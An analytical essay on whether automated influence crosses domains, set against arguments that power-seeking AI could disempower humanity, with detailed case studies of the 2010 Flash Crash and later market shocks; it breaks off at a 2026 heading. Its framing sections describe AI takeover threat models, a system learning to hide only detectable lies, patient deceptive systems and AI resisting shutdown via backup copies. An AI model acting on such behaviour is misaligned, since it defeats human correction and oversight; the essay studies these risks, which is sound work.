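# Does Automated Influence Stay in One Market? Evidence from Trading Algorithms, Social Media Feeds and Pricing Software

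## Does automated influence stay in one domain?

Software now makes a large share of the decisions in several industries, including which stocks to trade, which posts to show people and what to charge for a hotel room. A domain is a bounded area of activity with its own participants and rules, such as a futures market, a social media platform or the rental housing market of one city. An algorithm's actions in one domain can also affect another. A fall in stock prices can affect people who own no stocks, and the order of posts in a feed might influence how someone votes.

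Some researchers think that misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend, could take power from humanity as a whole. Their argument has to show how problems in one domain could spread to all the others, and people disagree about whether it can. Trading, ranking and pricing software provides some evidence, because it already has a great deal of influence within its own domains. However, it is far simpler than the AI systems in the argument, which limits what anyone can infer from it.

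### Three kinds of software

In high-frequency trading (HFT), programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, usually taking small positions that the firm holds only briefly. HFT is a type of algorithmic trading, which is any trading where a program chooses the time, price or size of an order. Someone who sells a few shares through a phone app may well be selling to an HFT firm, which hopes to resell them almost immediately for a fraction of a cent more.

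A recommender system selects and orders what each user of a platform sees. Two people see different YouTube home screens because the software ranks videos by an estimate of what each person will watch.

A pricing algorithm sets or recommends a seller's prices using data on demand, costs or rivals. When a band announces a concert near a hotel and half the rooms sell, a pricing algorithm is usually why the remaining rooms cost more that evening than they did in the morning.

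None of these programs needs a plan, or any model of the world outside its task.

### The fifth premise

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a version of the argument that supporters and critics both still work from. Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, split it into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each a rough probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

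1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power (science, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that model accurately what gaining power would do for them. (65%)
2. People have strong incentives to build such systems. (80%)
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. (40%)
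4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and between them cause more than $1 trillion of damage. (65%)
5. Some of this power-seeking scales up, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. (40%)
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. (95%)

The product of the six numbers is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, and he asks readers to treat all the figures as very tentative.

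Disempowerment here means that humans lose the ability to steer outcomes that matter to them. The fifth premise is in one respect weaker than it seems, because it can hold without any single system winning. Carlsmith compares our position with that of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world goes even though no one person or institution rules it. Many misaligned systems competing with one another could leave humans without a say in the same way.

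If his first four premises come true, Carlsmith puts the chance that AI systems which had done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower everyone at 40%. He does not think it a foregone conclusion, especially if capabilities grow slowly enough for people to react. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, by his reckoning, and the United States went on governing itself after Covid-19, which cost it some $16 trillion on an estimate he cites. His number is as high as 40% because people would by then have deployed power-seeking systems on a large scale and failed to act on the earlier warnings.

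His total is proportional to this number. If the fifth premise is set at 10% and the others stay the same, the total drops to a little over 1%.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the argument at about this point. People usually expect AI systems to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful in this way but denies that much follows from it. Money would help him with many of his goals too, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that establishing the fifth premise requires showing that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and that the leading arguments barely address degree.

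Experiments have so far borne mostly on the earlier premises. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found no public example of an AI system seeking power against its developers' intentions. That finding is now out of date. By July 2026, *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring power-seeking in leading models, could cite several studies that had demonstrated worrying tendencies. However, it distinguishes single instances of unsanctioned behaviour in controlled settings from loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably correct a system or shut it down. More evidence of single instances makes the fourth premise more believable, but it does much less to support the fifth.

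### Correction and confinement

People would presumably fight back. In section 6.4 of his report, Carlsmith imagines deployed systems stealing money, seizing infrastructure or manipulating people on a large scale, and humans containing the damage. Firms might then recall products, legislatures might pass laws, and a frightening enough failure could bring a worldwide ban on some kinds of system. As precedents, he notes that high-profile nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the US (too much, he suspects) and that scientists have held back from human cloning.

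He also describes how correction could fail. Capabilities may grow too fast for anyone to learn from the accidents. Safety measures may be expensive or reduce performance, in which case careful developers fall behind careless ones. A fix may treat only the symptom. For example, a system penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that developers detect. A system with long-term aims might behave well long after deployment, until seeking power openly is worth the risk. Warnings don't guarantee a response either. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but emissions remain an unsolved problem.

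We can test part of this against the history of trading, ranking and pricing software by checking how long responses to past incidents took and whether commercial pressure weakened them. That history offers no test of the patient, deceptive system, because a pricing program has no long-term aims.

In section 6.5, Carlsmith considers whether humans might share power with a misaligned system instead of losing it. People might be unable to get rid of the system without consequences they are unwilling to accept, perhaps because it controls powerful weapons or has made so many backup copies that only shutting down the internet would destroy them all. They might then reach a compromise with it or limit its influence to some contained domain. Carlsmith spends only a few lines on this and doubts that the arrangement would be stable. If the system has long-term goals and has already gained power that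 people could not take back, it still has reasons to seek more, and its presence in the world would keep giving it chances to do so.

His doubt is based on the system's goals. He leaves open how well the boundaries between domains contain influence when nothing is deliberately trying to cross them, and a different argument starts from that question.

### Why misalignment might spread without a plan

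*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence without any AI system trying to take it, as AI slowly replaces human labour and judgement in the economy, culture and states. According to the paper, these societal systems serve people tolerably well at present partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI could remove that need. The paper uses "misaligned" to describe a whole system, such as an economy that has stopped producing what humans want.

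One reply is that a healthy system can keep another in check. For example, states regulate markets, and voters can remove governments. Section 5 of the paper responds in three steps.

First, the connections between systems work equally well for good and bad purposes. An industry that a government restrains can also lobby that government. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect misalignment to stay inside one societal system, since there will be opportunities and incentives to use it against the others. They add that AI systems might find these opportunities more effectively than people do.

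A rescue can also move the problem from economics to politics instead of solving it. If AI takes over most paid work and the state supports everyone with taxes on AI profits, citizens can eat, but they depend on the state and the state no longer depends on their taxes. Needing those taxes has historically been one reason for rulers to listen to citizens.

Finally, in each system, anyone who gains influence can benefit from using it to gain influence in another. Companies that build AI already have a commercial reason to resist some regulation of it, and states have strategic reasons to compete in developing it.

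The paper's appendix lists the channels through which the economy, politics and culture influence each other. Money influences culture through advertising and media ownership, and politics through lobbying and campaign donations. Governments shape the economy through laws and taxes, and culture through school curricula and limits on expression. Culture in turn influences what people vote for and what they are willing to buy.

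This is a good argument that influence can cross from one system to another, but a weaker argument that it usually will. Tobacco companies did gain influence in politics, but many governments eventually restricted smoking and cigarette advertising, so the example also shows a check that worked, though late. Critics dispute the wider thesis of gradual disempowerment, but we can observe whether influence crosses between systems. Trading and recommendation algorithms are sensible places to look, although Kulveit and colleagues mention them only in passing, as examples of choices that people have already delegated to software.

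### Effects and control

Suppose a company runs the only ferry to a small island and uses software to set the fares. One weekend, a fault triples them. Day-trippers stay at home, the island's hotel loses bookings and the baker throws away bread. The fault has harmed two other businesses, but the hotelier still sets room prices and the baker still decides how much to bake. On Monday, an engineer restores the fares.

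Now suppose the software works perfectly. The ferry company uses its profits to buy the island's hotel and has the same program set room rates. Nobody has lost a booking or any bread, but the company now controls the hotel's prices, which it did not before, and engineers can't undo that by repairing the software.

The faulty weekend is a spillover of effects, meaning harm, cost or changed behaviour outside the domain where the algorithm operates. The purchase is a spillover of control, because the algorithm or its owner can then decide outcomes in another domain, not merely disturb them. The fifth premise depends on this second kind of spillover. Disturbance, however expensive, does not prove it if people in the other domain keep the power to decide and to repair.

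The distinction is not always clear. If the hotelier habitually copies the ferry's price changes, the ferry software partly determines the room rate, although the hotelier could stop copying at any time. It also matters who gains power. In the purchase, the new power goes to the ferry's owner, a person using a program. The owner is more like the companies and states that Kulveit and colleagues describe than like Carlsmith's machines, which seek power in ways nobody intended.

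Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, draws a related distinction between power over people, which is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, and power to do things, which one party can gain without anyone else losing any. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients gain too. Bales treats influence over the direction of civilisation as separate from both. An AI system could therefore become very capable without disempowering anyone, and anyone who predicts disempowerment has to explain how greater capability would lead to it.

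Bales uses a stock-trading system to show that how much an AI system would gain from controlling society depends largely on how broad its goals are. A system meant to advise on one trade within the next minute would gain little, while one meant to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, would gain far more. High-frequency trading programs are close to the narrow end of this range. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, and that the case for expecting those is speculative.

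### Four questions for each case

Nine cases from finance, social media and pricing bear on all this, from the crash in US share prices on 6 May 2010 to software that recommends rents in American cities. The same four questions apply to each:

- What left the domain?
- What carried it?
- Did control leave, or only effects?
- What stopped or reversed it, and how fast?

The second question matters because what carries the influence often determines the remedy. If influence travels through a link between two computer systems, someone can cut the link. If it travels through people who copy what they see, or through profits that a firm spends elsewhere, stopping it is harder and may require a law. The fourth question comes closest to testing Carlsmith's section 6.4. It includes speed because a trading halt within seconds and a court judgment after several years both count as correction, but only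 the halt would be much use against something that moves quickly.

Even full answers would cover only some of the stages that lead to catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list six: a harmful process begins, has real consequences, spreads widely, defeats attempts to stop it, becomes a disaster for civilisation, and leaves no way to recover. They argue that each stage needs its own evidence, and that severe disruption is a weaker claim than permanent loss. Some writers on AI risk cite flash crashes as a warning. A flash crash is a very fast and deep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours. It is evidence about how trouble spreads and how people stop it, but not about the last two stages.

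These cases also can't show how often automated influence spreads, since people know about them partly because it did. When a trading program fails and loses only its owner's money, there may be no inquiry or academic paper, but when it shakes a national market there will probably be both. That would make spread look more common than it is. Other spread may go uncounted, because losses of a few cents each across millions of people, or slight shifts in their opinions, are easy to miss, and regulators tend to write about problems they found and fixed. One well-documented case can still establish that a route between two domains exists, and how long people took to close it.

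## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes fell by more than 5% in five minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points and about $1 trillion of market value had disappeared, according to CNNMoney (2010). The fall began in a single futures market in Chicago, and within minutes trading programs had spread it to hundreds of shares and funds, some of which traded for a cent.

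The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash jointly with the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their staffs released preliminary findings on 18 May and a final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

### From one sell order to hundreds of shares

Political and financial news from Europe was worrying investors on 6 May 2010, and the Dow had already lost almost 4% before the sudden drop. Liquidity, which is how easily people can buy or sell something without moving its price, was also falling.

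At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. An E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The buyer gains $50 for each point the index rises and loses $50 for each point it falls, and the seller's gains and losses are the reverse. Each contract was worth roughly $55,000 that afternoon, so the order was worth about $4.1 billion. The company owned a large portfolio of shares and sold the futures as a hedge, to make up some of its loss if shares fell.

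According to the staffs' final report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no minimum price and no time limit.

The early buyers included HFT firms, which meant to resell quickly, investors who wanted to keep the contracts, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between equivalent assets. The E-mini and SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500, both follow that index. If the E-mini falls to 1,100 points while SPY still trades at the equivalent of 1,104, an arbitrageur can buy the future, sell the fund and gain four points, or $200 a contract, once the two prices meet. Many did this during the fall, selling SPY or the individual shares. Each trade slightly supported the futures price and pushed share prices down. The selling therefore spread from futures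 to shares without anyone making a mistake, through the same trades that keep the two prices in line on an ordinary day.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The buy orders still waiting in the market covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, paused trading in it for five seconds. CME's software does this automatically when a cascade of triggered orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction like the one that opens the market each day then sets a new price. Buyers came back, and the E-mini steadied at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. SPY followed.

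Many individual shares went on falling. Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, explained in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* (2010) that many firms that normally stand ready to trade shares had programmed their systems to pull back when a broad index moved abnormally. In *Remarks Before the Investment Company Institute's General Membership Meeting* (2011), she called these withdrawals rational for each firm but extremely disruptive in aggregate. The speed of the fall also frightened people. Many suspected a catastrophe they had not yet heard about and stayed out of the market until they knew more.

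Meanwhile, sell orders kept arriving. Many of them were stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once it drops to a price its owner has set. With no serious bids left, some orders were filled at stub quotes, prices such as one cent or $100,000 that dealers posted only to satisfy a duty to quote and never expected to trade at. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

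By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop, and most shares had returned to believable prices. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that the Dow closed down 347 points.

### How the program could speed itself up

The 9% rule makes sense when high volume means that many people want to buy, as it probably does on most days. But volume also counts trades in which one fast firm sells another a contract that neither intends to keep. Kyle, one of Kirilenko's co-authors, calls this the "hot potato" effect in a set of slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. Kyle argues that it increased volume, so the program sold faster and probably pushed the price down further.

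As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20,000 contracts a minute would change hands without the program. The program starts by selling 9% of that, or 1,800 a minute. If investors buy these contracts and keep them, the program's own sales add only a little to the volume, and its selling rate levels off at just under 2,000 a minute.

Now suppose that fast firms resell each of those contracts five times before anyone keeps it. Each contract the program sells then adds six contracts to the trading volume. The program sells 1,800 in the first minute, about 2,770 in the second and 3,300 in the third, then levels off near 3,900 a minute, about twice its initial rate, even though no additional investors want to buy.

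More generally, let B be the volume that has nothing to do with the program and k the number of resales per contract. The program's sales per minute then settle at

0.09B / (1 − 0.09(1 + k)).

When k reaches about ten, the denominator reaches zero and the selling rate never settles. Sales would keep accelerating until the order ran out or someone halted trading. With fewer resales, the loop still speeds up selling, but the rate eventually levels off.

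The program sold an average of about 2,600 contracts a minute while prices fell. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of the HFT firms and other intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts. If these firms had been the only buyers, they would have reached that level in a little over two minutes. After that, the price had to fall far enough to attract others willing to hold the contracts.

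### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had better data than almost anyone else who has written about the crash. Some of them worked for the CFTC, which receives a record of every E-mini trade with the accounts on both sides, the price, the second in which it happened and which side accepted the other's waiting order. They used the records for 3 to 6 May and sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded:

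| Class | How an account qualifies |
|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | One of the 16 busiest accounts among those that buy and sell all day but hold very little |
| Market Makers | Any other account of that kind (about 190 on an average day) |
| Fundamental Buyers and Sellers | Ends the day having bought or sold, on balance, at least 15% of the contracts it traded |
| Small Traders | Trades fewer than 10 contracts in the day |
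| Opportunistic Traders | Everyone else, including many arbitrageurs |

An account counted as buying and selling all day only if its end-of-day position averaged no more than 5% of its trading volume and its holdings varied only slightly from minute to minute. The researchers identified the High Frequency Traders and Market Makers using only their behaviour on 3 to 5 May, so an account that traded differently on the 6th stayed in its class.

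The 16 High Frequency Trader accounts did about 34% of all trading on the three earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash. But their combined holdings never went above about 4,000 contracts, while the fund company was selling 75,000.

The main test compares second-by-second changes in each class's holdings with price changes in that second and the 20 before it. The researchers measured this relationship in normal trading and then checked whether it changed while the price was collapsing. It changed for the Market Makers but hardly at all for the High Frequency Traders. For the High Frequency Traders, only one of the extra terms for the fall was statistically significant, and a joint test found no change.

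The High Frequency Traders tended to trade just before the price moved. From 3 to 5 May, they made 34% of the purchases that accepted a waiting offer to sell. Their share rose to 58% over the last 100 contracts before the price went up, then dropped to 15% over the next 100. The researchers thought this looked more like taking slower traders' out-of-date offers than like the traditional job of a market maker, who buys when others want to sell. The researchers also saw much the same pattern on 6 May.

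According to earlier drafts of the paper, high-frequency trading appeared to have worsened the fall. I think this is consistent with the published finding, because the two concern different questions.

A firm that always sells when its holdings approach a ceiling can usually find buyers. On 6 May hardly anyone wanted the contracts, so following the same rule added to the selling. The High Frequency Traders slowed the fall by buying in the first minutes, but shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively while the price dropped further. The published version reports only that these sales coincided with the further drop, since holdings and prices influence each other and its test cannot separate cause from effect. In his slides, Kyle concluded that the firms' holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

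The finding covers 16 accounts in one market. The data also leave out orders that nobody accepted, so a firm could have cancelled its bids without the researchers seeing it. High-frequency traders may have behaved differently in the stock market. Schapiro compared 2010 with a sudden fall on 28 May 1962, when the specialists who kept the market going did about 17% of the trading and were net buyers as prices dropped. In 2010, she said, high-frequency traders did well over half of the trading and were net sellers. Sudden crashes are older than trading software, but the 2010 crash was much faster and deeper. The Dow fell as much as 9.9% during the day, compared with 6.3% in 1962.

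### Disputes over the trigger

The final report did not name the seller, but officials confirmed that it was Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. The firm had already told CNNMoney that it was a "bona fide hedger" and one of perhaps 250 traders in the E-mini that day. Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC, told Congress that this trader and others had made hedges of similar size before. Kyle responds that this hedge was executed unusually quickly for its size, in a market where earlier price falls had already used up many of the buy orders.

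CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, immediately objected to the report, pointing out that the order was only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. That comparison isn't very informative, because so much of the volume was firms passing contracts back and forth. Kirilenko and colleagues' figures allow a better comparison. While the price was falling, Fundamental Sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought, and the program sold about 35,000. Without the program, long-term buying and selling would have roughly balanced if everyone else had behaved the same way.

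CME's other two figures are harder to dismiss. CME has an obvious interest in defending its own market, but it also has the trading records. The program sold more than half of the order while the price was rising, so selling on this scale did not force the price down once buyers had returned. In the steepest three and a half minutes, the program made less than 5% of all sales, well short of its 9% target, perhaps because it based its sales on the previous minute's volume while volume was climbing fast. The program may therefore explain how the market ran out of buyers better than it explains the final plunge.

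Most attendees at an industry conference also did not believe that one order was responsible, and they blamed nearly everyone else in the market, according to WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain*. Kirilenko and colleagues list several other contributors that researchers have proposed. Easley, Lopez and O'Hara found signs that, hours before the crash, trading was abnormally one-sided. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down, which would have cut futures off from buyers in the share market. They also found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price. This contradicts the argument by Nanex, a data company, that the program only posted offers and waited for others to accept them.

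In April 2015, American prosecutors and the CFTC charged Navinder Sarao, a trader living in Britain. It was the first time US regulators had alleged that manipulation played a part in the crash (Fortune, 2015). They accused Sarao of spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel so that other traders see supply or demand that isn't real. His program kept several large sell orders in the market at different prices. On the day of the crash, these orders totalled about $200 million and were changed 19,000 times before he cancelled them (Treasury & Risk, 2015).

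The criminal complaint against Sarao (BrokeAndBroker, *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*) alleges that his orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell orders waiting in the E-mini market. He also placed 135 orders totaling 32,046 contracts and cancelled 132 of the orders. The CFTC (2015) alleged that he contributed to the conditions that led to the crash, which is a weaker charge than causing it.

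Sarao later admitted to the allegations and to manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, according to the CFTC (2016). He pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and had to pay more than $38 million and stop trading permanently.

It remains unclear how much he contributed to the crash. His false sell orders could well have discouraged buyers and left fewer buy orders in the market when the big sale arrived. But the main cycle ended at 2:40 p.m. New York time, before the steepest part of the fall, although he kept placing the separate orders until about 2:45. He also manipulated the market on at least 11 other days without causing anything comparable. Large hedges had also been made on other days without a similar crash, so the most likely explanation is a combination of frightened traders, a fast sale made without regard to price, false orders,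 and many programs that stopped buying at the same time.

The original investigators could have found Sarao's orders. James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist in 2010, told Treasury & Risk that the investigators had the exchange's entire order book but did not look for spoofing because they had not considered it.

### Households, funds and companies

The crash plainly left the futures market. Whether it did much harm outside the financial markets is less clear.

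Some ordinary investors lost money through stop-loss orders. Financial Advisor gives the example of a $40 share with a stop-loss at $30. If the price drops straight from $40 to $20, the order sells at $20, because the $30 price triggers the sale but doesn't guarantee what the investor gets. In her 2010 speech, Schapiro cited an estimate that the crash triggered more than $2 billion of individuals' stop-loss orders in half an hour. If each had sold at 10% below the day's closing price, she said, those people would have lost over $200 million. She offered this figure as an illustration, not a count of actual losses. The buyers gained whatever the sellers lost.

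The crash also left some investors with tax bills. An interviewer for Marketplace (2011) told Schapiro that some listeners owed large amounts because their stop-loss orders had sold shares. Someone who bought a share years earlier for $10 and sold it for $25 in the crash has a taxable gain, even if they buy it back the next morning. Such bills hurt household budgets, but the evidence for them is a few listeners' reports.

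The evidence on fund withdrawals is weaker. By September 2010, investors had taken money out of equity mutual funds in every week since the crash. Schapiro found this troubling but acknowledged that it could have a variety of causes. In StatementDog's transcript of its 2010 third-quarter earnings call, CME described money moving from shares to bonds throughout 2010, not only after May. Without a comparison that separates the crash's effect from this wider shift, it is unclear how much the crash contributed to the withdrawals.

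If investors think a share can lose most of its value in seconds for no reason, they may demand a higher return for holding it, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. This effect is plausible, but no one has measured it. Schapiro warned of it in both speeches, but she did not name a company that had paid more or abandoned a share sale. A fall that reversed within half an hour is also unlikely to make a company cancel plans for a factory.

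In all of these cases, effects spread beyond the market where they began. Waddell & Reed's program gained no control over anything outside its own order, and it stopped after selling 75,000 contracts. Some fast traders made large profits that day, but the exchanges could still halt trading and cancel trades, and regulators could still change the rules.

### Cancelled trades and price limits

The exchanges cancelled about 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the price at 2:40. When an exchange cancels a trade, the buyer gives back the shares and the seller gives back the money. The cut-off produced some odd results, since an investor whose $40 share sold for $15 got it back but one whose $40 share sold for $18 did not. Cancellation also creates a risk for anyone who buys during a panic. If a firm buys a cheap share and sells a related fund as a hedge, it can lose money when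 the exchange reverses only the purchase. In September 2010, the SEC approved clearer rules on which trades exchanges would cancel.

Regulators also wanted to prevent such trades. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or limits trading when prices move too far. The US already had one for the whole market, but only a fall of at least 10% would trigger it, and the Dow was down 9.9% at its lowest point. In June 2010, the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares, which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The trial began with shares in the S&P 500 and later covered more shares and over 300 funds. In November, the SEC approved rules against stub quotes and required brokers to check orders for risk before sending them to an exchange.

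The trial had two weaknesses. A single mistaken trade could halt trading in a share, and the 10% trigger was too loose. Schapiro said the trigger would have left at least 98% of the trades in the 6 May disruption unaffected.

In April 2011 the exchanges proposed a replacement called limit up-limit down, which they began to use in 2013. It sets a moving band around a share's recent price and blocks any trade outside it. With a 5% band, a share that has been trading at $40 can trade only between $38 and $42, so an order cannot sell it for a cent. If the price reaches the edge of the band, buyers and sellers have 15 seconds to bring it back before a full pause begins. This gives buyers a little time to notice a low price, and a single bad order no longer stops trading.

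The corrections took from seconds to years. An automatic pause helped to stop the fall in futures within five seconds, and prices recovered in under half an hour. The first new circuit breakers took about a month, limit up-limit down took about three years, and the charges against Sarao took five years. The quick responses were already in place or could be adapted from existing rules. CFTC staff reminded futures exchanges in a May 2025 advisory, summarised by Charltons Quantum, that they must still keep such controls. Pauses and price bands limit how far a price can move before people can react, but they don't remove the causes of sudden falls, and markets have had several since.

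## Automated market crashes from 2014 to 2026

The price bands and circuit breakers that US regulators introduced after the 2010 crash apply to US shares. Three later shocks, which regulators or central banks investigated in detail, began elsewhere, in US government bonds, the British pound and European shares. In each, prices moved sharply for a few minutes and then mostly recovered. US shares also fell heavily one day in November 2026, but that fall was slower and did not quickly reverse.

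### Government bonds, 15 October 2014

The US government borrows by selling bonds called Treasuries, which investors then trade. A bond's yield is the yearly return for someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it until the government repays it, so yields fall when prices rise. At 9:33 a.m. New York time on 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year Treasuries was 2.02%. It fell to 1.86% over the next six minutes, then rose back to 1.99% in the five minutes after that. The bonds' price rose roughly 1.4% and then lost most of that gain.

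Many shares move that much in an ordinary morning, but this is the most liquid government bond market in the world. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report by the staff of five agencies, such a large and fast swing with no obvious trigger was unprecedented in the market's recent history. An hour earlier, weak retail sales figures had pushed yields down more than five times as much as a surprise of that size usually does. But no news came out at 9:33, and the staff found no single cause and no large order like Waddell & Reed's.

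Principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and almost entirely by software, did more than half of the trading that day. (The report avoids the term "high-frequency trading" because it is hard to define precisely.) During the twelve minutes, these firms made the largest share of the trades that pushed the price up and then down. They also offered to buy and sell smaller amounts, but kept the gap between their buying and selling prices small. The banks widened that gap and for a while offered almost no bonds for sale. The orders waiting in the market shrank to about a fifth of their usual volume.

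The swing reached other markets, but it was weaker in those less closely linked to Treasuries. Software keeps the prices of Treasuries and Treasury futures in line to within about five thousandths of a second, so the two moved together. Interest rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones, moved with them. Shares, currencies and commodities moved much less.

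After six minutes, sell orders began to outweigh buy orders, for reasons the staff could not identify. The platforms where the bonds themselves trade had no circuit breakers to end the episode. Trading never stopped, and nobody had to cancel a trade on the platforms the staff studied. The yield finished the day only 0.06 percentage points below the previous day's close, so any effect on the government's borrowing costs was probably small.

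### The pound, 7 October 2016

Starting at 12:07 a.m. London time on 7 October 2016, the pound fell from $1.26 to $1.149 in 38 seconds on one of the main trading platforms. London and New York were closed, China was on holiday, and some of the people on duty in Asia had little experience of trading sterling.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, could not establish who started the selling, but its *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017) explains why it continued. Many banks had sold currency options, which they hedge by trading the currency itself. Suppose a bank has given a customer the right to sell it £100 million at $1.24 to the pound. While the pound is at $1.26, the customer may never use that right, and the bank might sell £40 million as a precaution. If the pound drops to $1.22, the customer probably will use it, and the bank needs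 to have sold perhaps £70 million. It therefore sells another £30 million, which pushes the price down further. Some banks leave such hedging to software that does not account for whether anyone is buying.

Customers' stop-loss orders added to the selling pressure. Using data from 12 large banks, the BIS estimated that hedges and customer orders could have led to about £3.5 billion of sales as the price fell from its starting level to its low. A little over £2 billion changed hands on the two platforms it studied, so even part of that selling would have been a lot for the market to absorb.

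Twelve seconds into the fall, CME's software paused trading in sterling futures for ten seconds. A similar pause had helped to end the 2010 crash, but this one may have worsened the fall. CME handles only about 5% to 10% of sterling trading, so most trading continued during the pause. Some firms' software also uses CME's prices to set its own, so the pause left those firms with less information. Within 20 seconds, the waiting orders to buy pounds had run out on several platforms. BIS could not separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the price fall that triggered it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, concluded in *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* that investment banks and other dealers amplified the crash by withdrawing from the market.

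The pound was back above $1.20 in under a minute and had settled by about 00:20, about 2.2% below where it started. BIS noted that most of the automatic selling would have finished at around the lowest prices, which may have helped the market steady. Firms that had stopped quoting stayed out for two to 30 minutes, and many needed a manager's permission to restart their software.

The BIS found practically no spillover to other markets, which it called unique among such events, and no major bank lost a significant amount. Some firms said they had become more careful after a sudden jump in the Swiss franc in January 2015. The timing probably helped too, because British government bonds were not trading at midnight, and the pound had recovered most of its loss by the time they opened.

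A crash this short can still harm a company that was not trading at the time. Some currency options lapse permanently if the price touches a set level. A British importer that pays a supplier in dollars might hold an option that protects it from a weaker pound but lapses at $1.18. If the pound trades there for a few seconds at midnight, the importer loses that protection. The BIS worried that companies might hedge less if this happened often, but it found limited evidence of lasting effects from past episodes.

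### A mistyped order, 2 May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value, so the software produced an order worth $444 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

A pop-up box then displayed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader clicked through them. Limits that no trader can override blocked $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that splits large orders into small pieces and sells them over a day. Further controls suspended orders worth $163 billion while the algorithm ran. It had sold $1.4 billion of shares when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest of the order, 14 minutes after entering it.

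Two teams should have noticed the problem first. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how one team, covering for colleagues on leave, did not react to 284 alerts. The other team's system had filtered out most of the warnings the team should have received, and the team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had dealt with it. The London desk had no firm limit on the total size of such orders, although the bank's New York desk did. The regulator, which is part of the Bank of England, had repeatedly criticised the bank's trading controls since 2018. The two regulators fined the bank about £62 million in total.

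The algorithm sold shares in 13 countries. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes. Bloomberg's *Five-Minute ‘Flash Crash’ in Nordic Equity Markets Jolts Europe* reported that Stockholm's main index fell by as much as 8% and soon regained most of the loss. Sales of $1.4 billion are not enormous for a whole continent, but a public holiday in Britain may have left fewer buyers than usual. Verena Ross, who chairs the EU's markets regulator, said afterwards that the Stockholm crash showed a need to review temporary trading halts (Jones, 2022, *LME launches reporting of OTC positions after nickel chaos*).

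None of these three shocks had much effect outside the markets closest to it, but exchanges' trading halts did little to contain them. The bond platforms had no halts, and sterling's may have made its fall worse. BIS suspects that halts also worsened a plunge in share prices on 24 August 2015, because some parts of the market stopped while others went on trading. Citigroup's internal limits worked much better, blocking more than half of the order before it reached the algorithm. Otherwise, prices recovered mainly because traders came back, since nothing had happened to make a pound or a Swedish company worth 8% less than a minute earlier.

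### The share sell-off of 5 November 2026

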